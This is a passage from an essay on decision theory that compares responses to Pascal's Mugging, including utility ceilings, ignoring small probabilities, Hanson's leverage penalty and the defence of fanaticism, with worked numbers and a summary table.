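Suppose that saving n lives is worth

v(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/B)

where B is the ceiling. For small n this is almost exactly n, but v(n) never reaches B. With a ceiling of 10¹², or a trillion lives, the values are:

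| Lives saved | Value |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost exactly 1,000 |
| 10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.99 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁴⁰ | Just under 10¹² |

If deaths have a matching limit, the mugger's 10⁴⁰ victims count as about 10¹². At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, his threat is worth 10⁻⁸ of a life, or five thousandths of a cent, so the agent keeps its five dollars. Naming more victims won't help him, because a threat can't be worth more than its probability times the limit. A rival half as believable as the mugger makes no difference, since the agent would refuse anyway. The agent also turns down the lottery ticket, which is worth the same amount as the threat.

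The mugger can still get the money by being more believable. If p were 10⁻¹⁰, the agent would treat the threat as equivalent to losing 100 lives and would pay up to $500,000.

Valuing each extra life less than the one before isn't enough to stop the mugger. An agent that valued n lives at the logarithm of n would ignore a threat to 10⁴⁰ people, but the logarithm of a tower of five threes has some 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by a probability of 10⁻²⁰ removes only about 20 of them. One commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* proposed that utility should grow no faster than the length of the outcome's shortest description. This would work against threats written in up-arrow notation, because 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very short description. Another commenter found the idea plausible because killing 3↑↑↑↑↑3 puppies didn't feel much worse to him than killing 3↑↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky awarded him a mock prize for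 "Scope Insensitivity".

Krishnaswami argued in the same thread that a ceiling on utility has no downside, since one can replace any utility function f that is never negative with f/(f + 1), which stays below 1 and ranks all outcomes in the same order. But the replacement can change the ranking of gambles. An even chance of f = 3 or f = 0 has an expected utility of 1.5 on the old scale, which is better than a certain f = 1. On the new scale, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375, which is worse than the certain outcome's 0.5.

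The drawbacks come from the change in how the agent ranks gambles. With a ceiling of 10¹², the agent would rather save 10¹⁵ people for certain than have a 99.8 per cent chance of saving 10⁴⁰. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give an example with a fair coin. One gamble offers 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other offers 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs making the happy life 10⁷⁰ times as long.

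Beckstead and Thomas also show that such an agent's choices can depend on events it can't affect. Suppose the ceiling applies to all the good lives in the universe, and the mugger promises to create 10⁴⁰ more. If n good lives already exist elsewhere, the formula above makes his reward worth up to n + B times as much as one additional life. If distant galaxies contain 10¹⁸ happy people, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of the reward is worth a hundredth of a life, and the agent pays, but if they are empty, it refuses. Other curves avoid this result, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that no view of this kind avoids all such cases.

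A ceiling is even harder to defend for harms, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. An agent might also doubt that there is a ceiling. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of one, weighs the bounded and unbounded theories by their probabilities, and measures both on the same scale. Its 1 per cent credence in the unbounded theory contributes 10¹⁸ expected lives, so it pays the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that an agent that handles moral uncertainty this way, and gives any credence to an unbounded theory, will take the same long shots as an agent that is certain of that theory.

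### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that very small probabilities "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, called it Nicolausian discounting. An agent that ignores everything less likely than 10⁻¹⁵ leaves the mugger, his rival and the winning ticket out of its calculation, and keeps its money in all three cases.

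The threshold can't be very high. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. Its example of a gamble that does seem suspect is a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰, which leaves a wide range of possible thresholds between the two probabilities.

*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2025 LessWrong post by the user mhampton, collects several proposals for choosing a probability threshold. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015), Kaj Sotala proposes ignoring an event if the agent should expect it to happen less than once in a lifetime of similar gambles. Taken literally, this rule would let most drivers go without seat belts. Sotala also considers thresholds based on how much risk the agent will tolerate, but these are again partly arbitrary.

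Christian Tarsney proposed a less arbitrary threshold in 2020. He observed that agents are usually very unsure how much value the world will contain, whatever they do. This uncertainty can swamp a long shot so thoroughly that, for some levels of total value, taking it no longer gives the agent a better chance of reaching them. Tarsney suggested that this might happen at probabilities around one in a billion. Under his argument, the agent is allowed to refuse the mugger but isn't required to.

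Hiller and Hasan's mugger objected, in the case of blows to the head, that one can divide a large risk into small ones. The same objection applies to any threshold. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that an asteroid will devastate the Earth this century. A century has about three billion seconds, so the chance of an impact in any given second is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. An agent with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ could ignore the risk in each second and conclude that it has nothing to worry about. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* notes that whether the agent ignores a risk then depends only on how it describes the risk.

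Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair they call tail discounting. For each outcome, the agent considers the probability of getting something at least that good, or at least that bad. If that probability is below the threshold, the agent uses the outcome only to break ties. This deals with the asteroid case, because the chance of something at least as bad as an impact is one in a million, whichever second the asteroid hits.

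However, tail discounting makes choices depend heavily on the threshold. The agent would prefer a chance just above 10⁻¹⁵ of saving one person to a chance just below 10⁻¹⁵ of saving 10⁸⁰ people. It would also refuse to buy one lottery ticket for five dollars but would pay five million dollars for a million tickets in separate draws, because their combined chance of winning is 10⁻¹⁴, which is above the threshold.

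A mugger could also get around the threshold because p is the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the agent already thinks there is one chance in a thousand that simulators will kill 10⁴⁰ people, and that refusing the mugger would raise this by 10⁻²⁰. Both probabilities are too large to ignore, so the agent pays. The agent could also ignore tiny differences, but many tiny differences can add up to a large one, as the asteroid's seconds do.

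### Hanson's penalty

Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested in the 2007 thread that states of the world in which many people are hurt should correlate only weakly with what any random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky missed the point at first, but wrote "Aha!" when another commenter, Michael Vassar, repeated it.

The idea is that if the mugger is telling the truth, the lives of 10⁴⁰ people depend on one person's decision. Someone who knew only that he was one of the people involved should give himself about one chance in 10⁴⁰ of being the one who decides. As a commenter explained, everybody could meet the same absurdly powerful being, but they could not all be the person whose choice determines what it does to everyone else. The chance of having that much control over N people therefore falls roughly as 1/N.

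If s is the probability that the rest of the mugger's story is true and that he will act as he says, then

p ≈ s × 1/N, so pN ≈ s

The 1 in 10ⁿ prior stops a mugger from gaining by raising his bid, and it caps the expected harm at one life. If s is 10⁻²⁰, paying prevents an expected 10⁻²⁰ deaths, so the agent refuses. The rival faces the same penalty, so it no longer matters that he is only half as believable. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a linear prior to limit what such an agent can lose.

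Unlike a threshold, the penalty comes with a reason for the small probability, but several commenters found ways around it. The mugger with the factory farm of pigs avoids it because the agent, a person, might think it could never have been one of the pigs. A commenter replied that the penalty works only if the agent cares about exactly the beings it might have been.

Another commenter in the thread raised the case of a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3↑↑↑↑3 human deaths. Only two minds are involved, the giant's and the agent's, so a penalty based on the number of minds would be hardly any penalty at all. The commenter suggested that the agent should perhaps expect to be a figment inside the giant mind.

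A commenter in the thread also objected that the mugger could promise that all his victims will know they are victims. The agent doesn't have that knowledge, so if the story is true, the agent must be the one who decides. The story's probability under the Solomonoff prior depends on the length of its description. The commenter estimated this probability at more than 2 to the power of −10⁵⁰, which is far too large to offset a stake of 3↑↑↑↑3. Hanson's penalty therefore requires a different prior. A commenter thought it would have to be one under which Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument works. That argument holds that humanity probably won't last long because people alive today would otherwise be unusually early.

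The penalty also makes it difficult for evidence to change the agent's mind. Yudkowsky discussed this in a 2013 post, *Pascal's Muggle*, which *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* quotes at length. If the prior probability of being able to affect a googolplex of people is one in a googolplex, the agent needs about a googol bits of evidence to believe it, where each bit doubles the odds. No human experience contains that much, because the chance that someone's neurons would randomly rearrange and produce false evidence is always greater than one in a googolplex.

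The same thing happens with much smaller numbers. With s at 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ lives at stake, the probability p of the mugger's story is 10⁻⁶⁰. Suppose the mugger then stops the Sun at noon. If the agent has a one in a billion chance of hallucinating such a thing, seeing it can make the story at most a billion times more likely. That raises p to 10⁻⁵¹ and the expected harm to 10⁻¹¹ of a life, so the agent still refuses. Yudkowsky had a very similar objection to making a tie permanent by axiom.

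His solution was a "superupdate", in which the agent revises its prior after seeing sufficiently strange evidence. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* questions whether this is principled, because the agent could still have hallucinated the evidence. A mugger who can trigger a superupdate will also get his money, though it is arguably right to take someone seriously if they can stop the Sun.

The certified lottery is different because its odds are stipulated. In practice, an agent with Hanson's prior would hardly believe a certificate saying that its five dollars might save 10⁴⁰ people. But if it accepts that the chance is 10⁻²⁰, it buys the ticket, because the penalty affects only what the agent believes, and it still multiplies probabilities by values and adds the results.

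### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to explain why it is hard to find a decision rule without unwelcome implications. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

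Each trade looks like an improvement, but the final ticket looks much worse than the original one. A theory that accepts every trade is reckless because it will give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which is almost the same as fanaticism. A theory that rejects one of the trades, however large the devil makes the prize, is timid. The only other possibility is a non-transitive theory, which denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

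This result doesn't depend on expected utility theory. If a bigger prize can always make up for slightly lower odds, a finite number of small steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, a large enough prize at that probability is then at least as good as the original certain prize.

Ceilings and tail discounting are both timid, but Hanson's penalty isn't, since an agent that uses it can still be reckless whenever it knows the odds. Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas use it to construct a gamble, similar to the St. Petersburg game, that is better than each of its possible outcomes, so someone who has played it will always want to trade their winnings for another go. They also show that, on modest assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, which brings back Pascal's Wager.

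Wilkinson (2022) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* for accepting the long shots. He compares giving 2,000 dollars to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria with giving it to research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better, and that a large enough finite number of lives would justify the same choice.

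He argues, without relying on expected value theory, that people who reject fanaticism have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's and let their choices depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. In many cases, they won't rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more.

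Wilkinson answers the complaint that fanaticism is absurd by arguing that people have poor intuitions about probability. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in a hundred chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust a quick verdict on the certified lottery, but any reason to buy a ticket has to come from his other arguments.

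Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the argument from remote events against Russell and Goodsell. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, argues that fully satisfying anti-fanatical intuitions requires giving up one of three principles: that preferences shouldn't run in circles, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

An agent that accepts fanaticism should pay the mugger if p really is 10⁻²⁰. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* quotes a commenter who suggests that the agent might still keep its money under a richer treatment of strategic interactions, such as a policy of refusing, but who admits that this is speculation.

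The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the demand for a rule that covers every case. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he replies to Beckstead and Thomas that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can then set it aside without being irrational. That may be reasonable advice for a person, but it doesn't help with Yudkowsky's AI, which would still need a rule for when to set decision theory aside.

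### What cancellation leaves unchanged

The table adds the two kinds of cancellation to the comparison. The ceiling is 10¹² lives and the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵.

| Answer | Lone mugger | Rival half as believable | Certified lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fanaticism | Pays | Pays | Buys |
| Counter-mugging | Pays, as there is no rival | Pays | Buys |
| Merely possible muggers | Refuses if the remote totals tie | Refuses if the remote totals tie | Buys |
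| Ceiling on value | Refuses | Refuses | Doesn't buy |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Refuses | Refuses | Doesn't buy |
| Hanson's penalty | Refuses | Refuses | Buys, if it accepts the odds |

Cancellation leaves the agent's decision rule unchanged, and for an agent with unbounded utility that rule is reckless. A tie only keeps the agent from acting recklessly when it meets a mugger. Cancellation can seem to have no drawbacks because it doesn't require the agent to choose between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity. The agent doesn't have to treat 10¹⁵ and 10⁴⁰ lives as nearly equal, pick a threshold or doubt what it sees.

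*Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging* also finds a problem with using strange possibilities to offset other strange possibilities. Suppose a friend gives you a lottery ticket for your birthday with a one in ten million chance of winning 50 million dollars, so it is worth five dollars in expectation. Perhaps we live in a simulation whose makers dislike gambling and will punish you for accepting the ticket. The post questions whether you are 99.99999 per cent sure that this is false. A defender of cancellation could answer that the makers might just as well reward gamblers, but the post argues that this is more speculative, since so many religions oppose gambling. If the two possibilities don't cancel out, you should turn down the ticket to avoid the punishment, even though it is an ordinary birthday present.

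If the remote possibilities do match, they drop out of the devil's trades, just as they drop out of the certified lottery, and the agent makes all 50,000 trades.
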